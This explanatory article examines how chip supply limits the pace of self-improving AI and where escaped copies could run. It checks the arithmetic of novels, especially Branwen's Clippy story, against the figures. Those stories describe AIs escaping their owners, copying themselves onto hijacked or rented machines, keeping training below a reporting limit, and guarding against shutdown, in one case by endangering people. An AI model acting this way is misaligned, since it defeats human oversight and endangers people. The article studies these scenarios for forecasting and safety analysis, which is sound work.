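# Computing hardware and self-improving AI: how its supply affects the pace of growth and the places copies could run, in fiction and in forecasts

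## What does a self-improving AI need computing hardware for?

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI does the research that makes the next AI better at that research. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, later popularised the term. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that some definitions would cover almost any technology that contributes to its own improvement, while others require full automation. Neither kind of definition guarantees that progress speeds up, because even fully automated research can slow down if each discovery is harder to make than the one before.

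A self-improving AI is software, so it needs computers to run, test ideas and train its successors. The number of suitable machines and who controls them therefore affect how fast it could improve and where copies of it could run. Where copies could run matters a good deal if the system escapes its owners' control. A computer large enough to run a copy may still be far too small to train a better system. Novelists have made assumptions about both the pace of improvement and the places copies could run since the 1970s, and forecasters now make numerical estimates.

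### Weights, operations and chips

A language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values, which are then stored in a file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run a copy, meaning one running instance of the model. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the hardware multiplies numbers that represent the text by the weights and adds up the products. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. In the field, "compute" means both this work and the hardware that does it.

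Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute produces a model. Inference compute runs the finished model. Experiment compute is for testing research ideas, usually at a smaller scale, before developers commit to a full training run.

AI computing hardware is often measured in H100-equivalents, named after an NVIDIA chip that dominated AI work in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculates this figure in its *AI Chip Sales* database by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic (a low-precision format) by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 comes to about 2.3 H100-equivalents on this measure.

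### What training and running cost

Two approximations do most of the arithmetic in this subject. Let N be the number of parameters. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so producing a token costs about 2N operations. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change to make the prediction better. This costs about twice as much as the forward pass, since, as *CWM* (2025) explains, the hardware has to compute gradients for both the weights and the inputs. The total is 6N per token, and for training on D tokens:

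training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out this way of counting, and *Truncate or Not?* (2026) still calls it the usual convention. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Researchers study how best to split compute between model size and training tokens, as in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024).

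Training a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³, operations. An H100 can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, but real training runs fall well short of that peak. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes they reach 15 to 35% of it in the main phase. At 30%, the run takes about 790,000 chip-hours, or 33 days on a thousand H100s. At the paper's assumed rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, it costs between $1.2 million and $2.4 million.

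Producing one token with the finished model takes 2 × 70 billion, or 1.4 × 10¹¹, operations. The training run therefore took as many operations as producing 6 trillion tokens would. A cluster that has just trained a model can then run a great many copies of it, which is part of the worry about a "hardware overhang".

The approximations leave out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the text before it. The number of operations this takes per token grows with the length of the text. The formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* implies that a model that represents each token by 8,192 numbers would need double the estimated 2N operations per token at about 98,000 tokens of text. Attention adds little for short passages, but 2N can be a serious underestimate for an AI that works through a long research project with its whole history in view.

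### Memory and links

With the example model, one H100 can write a single stream of text at about 48 tokens a second at most. *A3C3* (2026) points out that each new token requires moving all the weights from memory to the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. At 8 bits per weight, the example model takes up 70 gigabytes. NVIDIA lists 80 gigabytes of memory for the H100 and a reading speed of 3.35 terabytes a second, so moving the weights once takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are idle for nearly all of that time, since the operation count alone would allow about 14,000 tokens a second in 8-bit arithmetic.

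Operators recover much of the loss by batching, in which the chip reads the weights once and uses them to extend many separate texts, each in effect handled by its own copy of the model. On these figures, about 300 copies could share each reading before arithmetic became the limit. But every copy also needs its own working memory for the text so far, called the key-value cache, which can rival the model in size, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The example leaves 10 gigabytes free, or about 33 megabytes for each of 300 copies, so memory would probably become the limit long before arithmetic did.

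Larger models do not fit on one chip. A model with a trillion parameters needs at least 13 H100s to hold its weights at 8 bits each, and the chips must pass partial results to one another for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, which reduces the number of operations, but all the weights must still be in memory. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) lists these designs among the things that worsen the problems with memory and the links between chips. NVIDIA's own connection between neighbouring H100s carries 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 128 for the standard connection inside a server. Chips also have to combine their results repeatedly during training, and *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) names communication as one of the bottlenecks in both training and running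 models.

The H100-equivalent is based on peak speed and doesn't account for memory or network links. The H800, a variant of the H100, has the same peak speed and so counts as one full unit, but Denain and Wu assume that developers get less work out of it because its memory and links are worse. Epoch AI itself calls the measure an imperfect proxy. A figure in H100-equivalents is best read as the most the hardware could do if the memory and the network kept up.

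### From hardware to pace

More chips allow more experiments, which already use most research compute, as far as outsiders can tell. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies, over roughly the following year. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are shares of spending, and experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so the gap in operations is probably smaller. An AI that produced good ideas a hundred times faster than people would still have to test them, and Cunningham and colleagues treat a shortage of experiment compute as one way the self-improvement loop could stall. For a sense of scale, Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that a million H100-equivalents could support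 dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

Hardware also limits the size of the largest training run. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, multiplies physical compute by the quality of the software to get "effective compute". In this framework, doubling the number of chips has the same effect as doubling the efficiency of the algorithms. This simplification is useful, but the evidence on scale discussed below counts against taking it literally.

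Hardware also limits how many copies of an AI can run. Davidson separates two conditions for AI to do a job. It must be capable enough, and there must be enough compute to run as many copies as the job needs. One copy that matches a good human researcher adds one researcher, while the large effects in most forecasts come from thousands of copies. Running copies in parallel already seems to help on some tasks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement for a family of models, reports that four cooperating agents scored better in less time than a single agent on three benchmarks, though they used more tokens. Those benchmarks cover web browsing, security and command-line work, and research may be harder to divide among agents.

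Some work has to be done in sequence, so extra copies can't replace a faster one. An operator can speed up a copy by spreading its weights over more chips, so that each chip reads a smaller part, until the time spent passing results between chips cancels the gain. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) analyzes this trade-off. In a toy model without limits on network bandwidth, the fastest copy costs only about three times as much per token as the minimum set by arithmetic alone. The cost gap between cheap and fast copies is much wider in real systems, which the paper attributes to the network that carries data between chips.

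All four routes draw on the same chips. Hardware running a copy is not available for experiments, and an AI company also has customers to serve. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, and by 2025 its computing capacity was split roughly evenly between the two. OpenAI says that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference, in which models write code for its own staff, grew 100-fold in six months. It gave no starting level, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what any laboratory spends on this, so the share may still be small.

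### From hardware to place

A copy can run only on hardware with enough memory for the weights and the cache, and enough speed to make the output useful. The memory needed depends on the precision of the weights. At 16 bits each, the example model's weights take 140 gigabytes and no longer fit on an 80-gigabyte H100. NVIDIA markets a 188-gigabyte version of the H100 for models of up to 70 billion parameters.

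Self-improvement in the same place demands far more of the hardware. The table applies the two approximations to a single H100. The training rows assume 30% of peak 16-bit speed. They also assume the work would fit in memory, which is generous.

| Task | Operations | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Write 1,000 tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model, at 8 bits per weight | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | about 21 seconds (memory sets the pace) |
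| Train a test model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | about 5 days |
| Train a new 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²³ | about 90 years |

So an AI confined to one such chip could think and try out ideas on very small models, but it could not build its own replacement from scratch in any useful time. Lighter changes, such as rewriting the software that runs it or adjusting existing weights with a little further training, need an amount of computing somewhere between the two.

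### Scarce and abundant

Whether hardware is scarce depends on what it is used for. It is scarce when the available machines barely meet the needs of one copy or one training run, or fall short of them, and abundant when they exceed those needs many times over. A thousand chips can be abundant for running a model but scarce for training the next one.

Better software reduces the hardware an AI needs, and can turn a shortage of chips into a surplus without any new ones. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, by a factor of 700 by 2026. The estimates they collect for the yearly gain range from 1.5-fold, for small models in pretraining (the main phase of training on text), to tenfold for the whole training process. Their own calculation uses threefold, an estimate for pretraining. If that rate held for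 six years, the 790,000 chip-hours in the example would shrink to about 1,080, or 45 days on one chip. The hardware needed to run a model of a given ability falls too. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several general measures of performance, though none of these tests AI research directly.

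An AI can contribute to such savings itself. OpenAI reports in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) that its model rewrote much of the low-level code that serves it to users, which helped cut serving costs by 20%. If the saving applied evenly, the same chips could do a quarter more work. This is the company's own account, and its engineers chose the targets, but it illustrates the mechanism that matters for the theory, in which software frees hardware to run more copies of itself. Economists dispute how far an AI could push this on a fixed stock of chips.

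Two things could keep computing hardware scarce. First, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so hardware that is plentiful for last year's model may be short for next year's. Second, software gains may themselves depend on scale. They cite evidence that pretraining algorithms improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scales but only 1.5 times at small ones. In the most extreme case they consider, better algorithms eventually stop helping until someone adds more compute.

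## What have stories assumed about the computers available to such a machine?

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, an American defence supercomputer takes over the world after linking up with its Soviet counterpart. Hardware plays almost no part in the plot. Colossus stays in one fixed installation, outgrows its design on its original machine and never needs another.

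David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972), a novel about an AI that tries to preserve itself, includes an early fictional computer virus that spreads processing over other people's machines. A writer who allows this has to make assumptions about how many of those machines there are, how much each can hold, and what a program scattered over them can do.

### Twenty thousand mainframes

Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) gives specific figures for the computers available to its program. In 1974, a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada writes a program that takes as much storage as it can on any computer it can reach over data links, without disturbing the computer's normal work. Donald Byrd of Indiana University wrote in the computer magazine *Byte* (1981) that the program grows from 114 systems after two days to 7,700 about two years later. All of them are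 IBM 360s, a line of mainframes from the 1960s.

By 1977 the program, now called P-1, converses in English and says it controls almost every computer in the United States. These are 20,000 mainframes with 5,800 megabytes of memory in total, an average of 0.29 megabytes each. A single H100 GPU has 80,000 megabytes, nearly 14 times as much as all of P-1's computers combined.

P-1 is not a language model, but its 5,800 megabytes could hold a small modern one, with 5 billion parameters at 8 bits each. If every one of P-1's mainframes did a million operations a second, which is generous for a typical machine of the period, and the links between them added no delay, together they could generate about two tokens a second. Even on these assumptions, training the same model on 100 billion tokens would take them about 4,750 years.

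The links would in fact have been very slow, and Ryan has his program look for something better. P-1 learns of Crysto, an experimental memory that is faster than the magnetic core memory of the day and large enough to hold the entire networked program. It pays its creator to build a 4-gigabyte unit, equal to the memory of about 13,800 of its average mainframes. P-1 already controls more than 4 gigabytes, but that memory is scattered over 20,000 machines. At an assumed 2,400 bits a second, a telephone line would need 16 minutes to carry the contents of one 0.29-megabyte machine, so the program would spend most of its time waiting for data from its other machines.

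P-1 also looks for a safe place to run. It identifies power failures and people as its main weaknesses, so it tries to get into Pi-Delta, a secure military computer centre that can keep itself going for long periods. The novel ends with an assault that destroys everything in the building, but months later a terminal at Waterloo prints a reply. Ryan uses large, concentrated hardware to make the program more capable and scattered hardware to keep it alive, a division that returns in much later fiction.

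Writing in *Byte*, Byrd found P-1's accomplishments "wildly improbable". He thought the IBM mainframes of the 1970s were too weak for such an intelligence, and suggested that Ryan could have set the book in the 1990s, on imaginary future computers. The later date would have helped with memory and speed, but not with Byrd's objection to the software. The student gets his learning method from an article on teaching matchboxes to play tic-tac-toe, in which moves that lead to defeat gradually drop out. Byrd calls this method interesting but extremely elementary, yet from that start the program teaches itself an enormous amount about the world and speaks English about as well as a native speaker.

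In James Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), a limited supply of hardware is a safety measure. Researchers want to find out whether a more intelligent computer network would resist interference. They install a test system, Spartacus, on a space station, give it many processors of its own and small flying drones for repairs, and then start switching processors off. As a last resort, they can cut the power. That precaution is inadequate because Spartacus ensures that cutting the power would also kill the people on the station.

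### Enough computers to think slowly

In Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), the world's networks have room for an AI but can run it only very slowly. The villain, the Mailman, communicates by teleprinter and takes so long to answer that the other characters suspect he is off the planet. Erythrina, one of the two main characters, eventually concludes that he is a program. A US National Security Agency team had written its core about ten years earlier to protect computer systems. It ran slowly and used vast amounts of storage. Erythrina guesses that someone left a copy in the system after managers shut the project down.

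She says the Mailman needed hours of processing to sustain seconds of self-awareness, while ordinary programs handled anything that called for a quick reaction. She also says that his programs had been running for several years, but he had accumulated only fifteen or twenty hours of human-type awareness. The two statements are fairly consistent. If "several" means three, he was aware for one hour in every 1,300 to 1,750, and an hour of processing for two or three seconds of thought gives a ratio of 1,200 to 1,800. If the 70-billion-parameter example model, which writes 48 tokens a second on one H100, ran 1,500 times slower, it would write about 115 tokens an hour.

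The Mailman's core program grows partly through its own workings and partly because the networks around it become more powerful. This is the reverse of a hardware overhang, since the software exists before hardware fast enough for it. Vinge expects the hardware to catch up. Erythrina, who is old and ill, is transferring herself into the same kind of program and expects to be as slow as the Mailman until she can design faster processors. Her companion reflects that everyone will someday own what now takes a planet's resources.

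Vinge also recognizes that borrowed computing can be detected. When Erythrina and her companion seize non-critical processing across North America, they become the continent's biggest computer users within seconds. Anyone monitoring the system could see the drain, and ordinary users might notice longer delays.

### A training run below the reporting limit

In his short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), Gwern Branwen tries to imagine a fast takeoff using only the kinds of neural network and scaling effect that researchers already knew. The story contains more hardware figures than any of the earlier books. The AI begins as HQU, an experimental model at a fictional company, and comes to think of itself as Clippy, after an evil AI in a text it has read.

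An international agreement in the story requires developers to report training runs above 50,000 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, the work a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second completes in a day. The reporting threshold is therefore about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and about five times the training compute of the 70-billion-parameter example model.

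HQU stays under the limit and trains for about a day on a cluster of 4,096 chips of a future type. A company today would need about 170,000 H100s running at 30% of peak speed to reach that limit in a day, so each fictional chip would have to do the work of 41 of them. The story is set in an unspecified year of this century, which leaves time for chips to improve that much.

The size of the model is harder to reconcile with the limit. HQU's weights take up 50 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 625 H100s. At 8 bits per weight, that is 50 trillion parameters. By the usual approximation, a run at the limit could train such a model on only about 14 billion tokens, or one for every 3,500 parameters. The small test model in the table above was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The story's figures can still be consistent if HQU uses only a small part of its weights at each step, as mixture-of-experts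 models do. With 2 trillion training tokens, the limit would allow 360 billion active parameters, less than 1% of the total.

### One slow host, then rented chips

The first copy outside the company runs on a single cloud server with access to a few dozen terabytes, which is barely enough. It runs "agonizingly slowly", much like the Mailman, which is realistic. If each step of thought needed all 50 terabytes, even memory as fast as an H100's would take 15 seconds to deliver them, and a server's main memory or disks would take longer. A model that used only 1% of its weights at a time would be slowed less. The speed of the copying is more doubtful. Sending 50 terabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes 11 hours, but in the story the transfer takes only part of one night.

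Clippy soon spreads over more machines and acquires several hundred million dollars, which it spends on cloud computing at $50 million an hour. Branwen gives no price per chip, but at $2.50 per chip-hour, this would rent 20 million H100s at once. The $1.50 to $3 range that Denain and Wu assume gives between 17 million and 33 million. For the story to work, that many chips would have to exist (the world's chip stock is discussed below), be idle on a Sunday and be available to a new customer. At 30% of peak speed, the 20 million chips would pass the reporting limit in about 12 minutes. Renting them would use up $300 million in six hours, so Clippy could run on them only briefly.

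The story puts Clippy's gain from this purchase at more than a hundredfold but doesn't give the baseline. If the baseline is the original training cluster at the reporting limit, the figure is consistent, since 20 million H100s are about 120 times 170,000.

Critics doubted that anyone could buy so much so quickly. They pointed out that cloud companies and banks check large customers and may ask for documents or a meeting in person. Others replied that an AI could set up a company and hire people to attend the meetings. In the story, cloud accounts have default limits, and Clippy applies to raise them. The larger difficulty, which none of this settles, is whether the providers would have the chips to sell.

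### What ten times the compute buys

The rented machines vary widely and are poorly connected, so Clippy gives up on training a new model on them. Search needs far less communication between chips than training does. The program generates many possible sequences of actions, estimates how each would turn out and picks the best, and separate machines can explore different sequences with little contact.

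Branwen attaches a rule to the benefit: ten times as much compute for search might buy something like 200 Elo points. Elo ratings come from chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts the result. A player who is d points stronger has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In a game without draws, this is the chance of winning. A player with an even chance who gains 200 points then has a 76% chance, which the story rounds to 75%. A hundredfold increase in compute adds 400 points, which raises an even chance to 91%. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so under this rule the odds of success grow in proportion to the square root of compute.

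| Compute for search | Elo gain | Chance of success, starting from 50% | Chance of success, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 200 | 76% | 3% |
| 100 times | 400 | 91% | 9% |
| 1,000 times | 600 | 97% | 24% |
| 10,000 times | 800 | 99% | 50% |

A hundred times the hardware therefore makes Clippy likely to succeed at a task already within its reach, but still unlikely to succeed at one that was nearly hopeless. The rule also may not hold outside games, which have fixed rules and an obvious winner. The story extends it to proving theorems and analyzing source code. That seems reasonable for theorems, since a computer can check a finished proof, but there is no such check for a plan that depends on how people will react.

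### A claimed billion devices

Clippy next gains control of a billion ordinary devices. These have adequate computing power of their own, "such as discrete GPUs" (separate graphics processors), and according to the story, manufacturers make more than 100 million of these a year. A billion would be about ten years' production, and every unit would have to be still working, switched on and connected. Clippy gets into the devices through a flaw in Linux, but most home computers with graphics cards run Windows. Phones could make up the number, because Android uses the Linux kernel, but a phone has much less computing power.

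In Branwen's story, small devices run models made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Many devices run tiny versions that do a single job. Others run compressed copies that are 1% less capable than the original at 1% of its size, and these supposedly fit on ordinary smartphones. But the original is 50 terabytes, so a copy at 1% of its size would take up 500 gigabytes. A phone with 8 gigabytes of memory would need a model compressed more than 6,000-fold, or about 60 such phones would have to run one copy together.

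A billion devices with 8 gigabytes of memory each could together hold the weights of 160,000 uncompressed copies. But Clippy, like P-1, is much too large to fit in the memory of one device.

The claimed gain in computing power is more than 10,000-fold, and the story's closing calculation shows how Branwen arrives at numbers of this size. Branwen counts each of the 4,096 original chips as at least eight regular devices, so the training cluster equals 32,768 devices. Clippy sets aside half a billion devices for research, equal to about 15,000 clusters. Over seven days they do about 107,000 times the work of HQU's one-day run, which the story gives as "100,000× or so". Clippy doesn't acquire the devices until the third day, so 76,000 would be closer, but the difference hardly matters here.

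The figure of eight matters more. An ordinary device in the story does as much work as five H100s if HQU used its whole allowance, or half an H100 if it used a tenth. Today's average phone or home computer falls far short of either. The calculation assumes that household electronics have nearly kept pace with specialised AI chips, and the billion devices would provide much less computing power if they had not.

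*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* also treats computing on scattered devices as equivalent to computing in one cluster. An anonymous commenter on LessWrong who had programmed supercomputers thought this absurd (the effect of slow internet links is discussed below). Even in the story, the links impose a serious limit. Clippy gathers experience in simulated environments at up to a billion seconds per second, or about 114,000 years every hour, but this consists of a billion separate hours run in parallel. For one device to benefit from what another has learned, all of them must exchange updates, and each exchange takes several hours.

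If a round takes four hours, four days allow 24 rounds. Training a model normally involves a long series of small corrections. In the story, Clippy avoids this with a learning method that can take very large steps. Researchers train on large batches of data, but beyond a certain "critical batch size" a larger batch adds little. The story has already used this idea to explain why HQU could train so fast on a single cluster.

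### One large machine

Clippy already controls a billion devices but still wants a supercomputer. It finds a secret prototype that can do about 10²¹ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of a million H100s. The machine has 500 terabytes of memory, all of it SRAM, a fast and expensive type that chips normally carry only in small amounts next to their arithmetic units. At full speed, it would reach the reporting limit of 50,000 petaflop-days in 72 minutes.

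The memory could hold the weights of ten copies and nothing else, so the story's limit of a few copies at once is reasonable. Clippy values the hardware for its speed, which in the story is up to 10,000 times faster on some problems, and would be content with a tenth of that. A thousandfold gain is ambitious but has some basis. A single copy of the 70-billion-parameter example model would run about 290 times faster on an H100 if it never had to wait for memory. The rest of the gain would have to come from faster arithmetic and shorter connections.

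This machine plays the same role as Crysto in Ryan's novel 45 years earlier. Each program controls far more hardware in total than the single machine contains, but wants the machine because its components are close together. That makes it much better than a billion distant processors for work that has to be done step by step.

### Where the chips are not enough

The last step is to train a new model from scratch, a thousand times larger than the old one. If the training data grew in the same proportion, the formula 6 × N × D implies that the run would take a million times as much compute as HQU's. Clippy's devices provide about 100,000 times HQU's compute in a week, so they would need ten weeks at perfect efficiency, ignoring slow connections. In the story, however, training by normal methods would take decades, and people would shut the network down long before it finished.

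Branwen therefore has Clippy, which has by now done more research on scaling laws than all of humanity, discover a better training method that cuts decades to days. Shortening twenty years to three days is a gain of about 2,400 times. Clippy has to achieve this in less than a week, while the 700-fold saving that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for GPT-2 took the entire field seven years.

The plot depends on a discovery that lets Clippy train a successor. A billion devices let Clippy run many copies and search for ideas on a huge scale, but they do not let it train a successor. They help with that only indirectly, by supporting the research that leads to the discovery. A reader who doubts that research can go so fast can accept every hardware figure in the story and still reject the ending. The old model's abilities would still grow rapidly through search, but only because the same model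 had more time to think.

The finished model is a thousand times HQU's size, so its weights would take up 50 petabytes. In the story, a thousand copies are soon running on the billion devices. That works out at one copy per million devices and 50 gigabytes on each, more than a typical phone could keep in memory.

In Branwen's story, Clippy's total computing reaches a thousand times that of the largest earlier training run in a week. The story assumes that the largest runs double in size every 18 months, so a thousandfold increase would normally take 15 years. At the four- to fivefold yearly growth that Cunningham and colleagues report for frontier models, developers would achieve the same increase in four to five years without stolen hardware, so the speed of Clippy's growth is more remarkable than its size.

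In the story, humanity also accounts for 10% of all the compute ever spent on the largest runs, and Clippy for the other 90%. This doesn't quite follow. If there is one largest run per period, each twice the size of the one before, humanity's total is only about twice its latest run, and Clippy's share would be 99.8%. The 90% figure would be right if humanity had spent more than a hundred times the compute of its largest run, which is possible if many companies had trained models of similar size.

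In the story, the new model overcomes at least six "hardware overhangs", but the story uses the phrase loosely. Two of the six fit the usual meaning, which is that existing machines can run far more AI than anyone had managed: pooling the world's hardware for search, and shrinking the model so that millions of instances can run. A third, correcting flaws in the model's design, is an ordinary software gain. Another is the experience curve, a pattern in which a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative output doubles. The story assumes a 10% fall per doubling and 16 doublings, which leaves 18.5% of the original cost, or about a fifth. The arithmetic is correct, but experience curves usually describe industries that learn over years of production, and a week of intense computing may not have the same effect.

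### The single lucky run

All of this starts from one unusually successful training run. Researchers in the story had believed a model would need to be at least a hundred times larger before it understood itself as an agent in the world, but HQU reaches that point early through very large batches and some luck. As a result, Clippy has no equal, and it finds the world's spare computers unguarded.

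In the discussion of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, one reader who knew many of the papers behind the story could not work out a structure for HQU that fitted everything the story says about it. Another thought the way HQU adopts Clippy's goals very implausible. A broader criticism was that the story has only one capable actor. Critics argued that if a general model could find valuable flaws in common software, thousands of specialised models would have found them first. The billion idle machines would then be unavailable, because their owners would have repaired them or someone else would already be using them.

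Defenders pointed out that general models have beaten specialised ones before, as when GPT-2 led on many language tasks for which people had built dedicated systems. They added that software flaws can remain unfixed for years, because people who find them may sell them to governments rather than report them. One commenter agreed that it was somewhat implausible for a single engineer to train Clippy when no comparable specialised models existed, and suggested that the story's rules on large training runs would have to explain it. The same commenter thought a big lead was more likely if the model came from a major corporate or government project. That is probably right, but it changes the hardware assumption, because a project of that size would be well above the reporting limit and the story depends on a run small enough that nobody pays attention to it.

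### Keeping the machines running

The later part of the story also assumes that computers keep working after the AI has turned on the people who maintain them. A LessWrong reader objected that power stations would soon stop, and that Clippy would have to replace mines, pipelines, factories and repair crews with whatever robots it already had. Even if Clippy won, the reader argued, it would face months in which the failure of any link in the supply chain could destroy it. The reader also thought people could shut down the major data centres and internet exchanges within minutes, though with serious consequences.

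Branwen replied that turning off the internet is harder than it sounds, since satellite networks would keep operating, and that running some computers takes much less electricity than running both computers and human civilization. He argued that the remaining supply would leave plenty of time to solve the problem. His comparison of the quantities is fair, but it does not explain who would operate the power stations in the meantime or replace chips and cooling equipment as they failed. In Ryan's 1977 novel, P-1 recognized the same weakness and looked for a building with its own power supply.

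## Can an AI speed up its own development if the stock of chips is fixed?

In Branwen's story, Clippy needs a billion stolen devices to find a faster way of training. Some researchers think an AI could speed up its own development on the chips its developer already has. In this scenario, called a software-only intelligence explosion, better software (algorithms, training data and the tools around a model) makes AI progress accelerate while the stock of chips stays fixed. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that such an explosion need not wait for factories to make chips, and that it would quickly make safety rules based on counting chips obsolete.

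### When the loop speeds up

An AI that does research improves the software, so the same chips can run more copies or better ones, which do more research and improve the software again. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further gain takes more work. Progress accelerates only if the research force grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model that measures progress in research papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as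 many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many of them would fit into eight months. In reality, progress would eventually slow because there is a limit to what software can do on a given machine.

The usual measure of this race is r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If we ignore the effort that researchers waste by working in parallel, then:

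time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. With r = 3 and a first doubling in one month, the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. With r = 0.7 and the same first doubling, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even in this slower case, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson think is roughly comparable to the present yearly gain from software and hardware together. So progress could be very fast for a year even if each doubling takes longer than the last.

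Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human research effort. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, its central estimates run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson adjust upwards for new abilities and for improvements made after the main training phase, and arrive at 1 to 4.

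However, hardware also grew during the years these figures cover. This growth allowed more experiments, and each new scale of hardware may have brought its own easy discoveries. For a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess to between 0.5 and 2, which allows for either a fizzle or an explosion.

### The compute objection

The case for a fizzle is mainly about the compute needed to test new ideas. Economists describe inputs that depend on each other with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, formula:

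Y = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here, Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight a sets the relative importance of the two inputs, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ).

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving only the compute term. With K fixed at 1 and equal weights, the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times its starting value, however many researchers there are and however clever they are.

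| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with 100,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 316 | none |

Tom Davidson sets out and responds to this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very powerful AI. Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Writers at Epoch AI had used an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, or a ρ of about −0.4, and concluded that a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

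The ceiling limits the pace of progress. A sixfold pace would still be very fast, but it couldn't last, because once extra researchers add almost nothing, ideas keep getting harder to find and progress slows again.

### Reasons to expect a higher ceiling

Davidson doubts that we can learn much about AI research from these estimates. They often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an explosion would multiply the labour available per chip by thousands or more. This is a good reason to distrust the low ceilings, although it doesn't show that the true ones are higher.

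Estimates over longer periods tend to give a ρ nearer zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because a business with too many workers for its machines eventually finds new ways to use the workers. Davidson thinks that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise research in days or weeks rather than decades. But they would have to find out which new methods worked, and that might take experiments.

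The economic data also cover the number of workers but not how smart or fast they are. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median guess was six times faster.

Davidson also finds the ceilings implausible. At ρ = −0.4, trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up AI software progress less than sixfold. He thinks they could do far more by running smaller experiments, designing them better and stopping them once the result was clear. He considers any ceiling below tenfold implausible and has some doubts about one below thirtyfold. He bases this judgement on conversations with AI researchers, and accepts that a sceptic could still insist on a low ceiling.

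A stronger reply is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments then grows along with the labour, even with a fixed number of chips.

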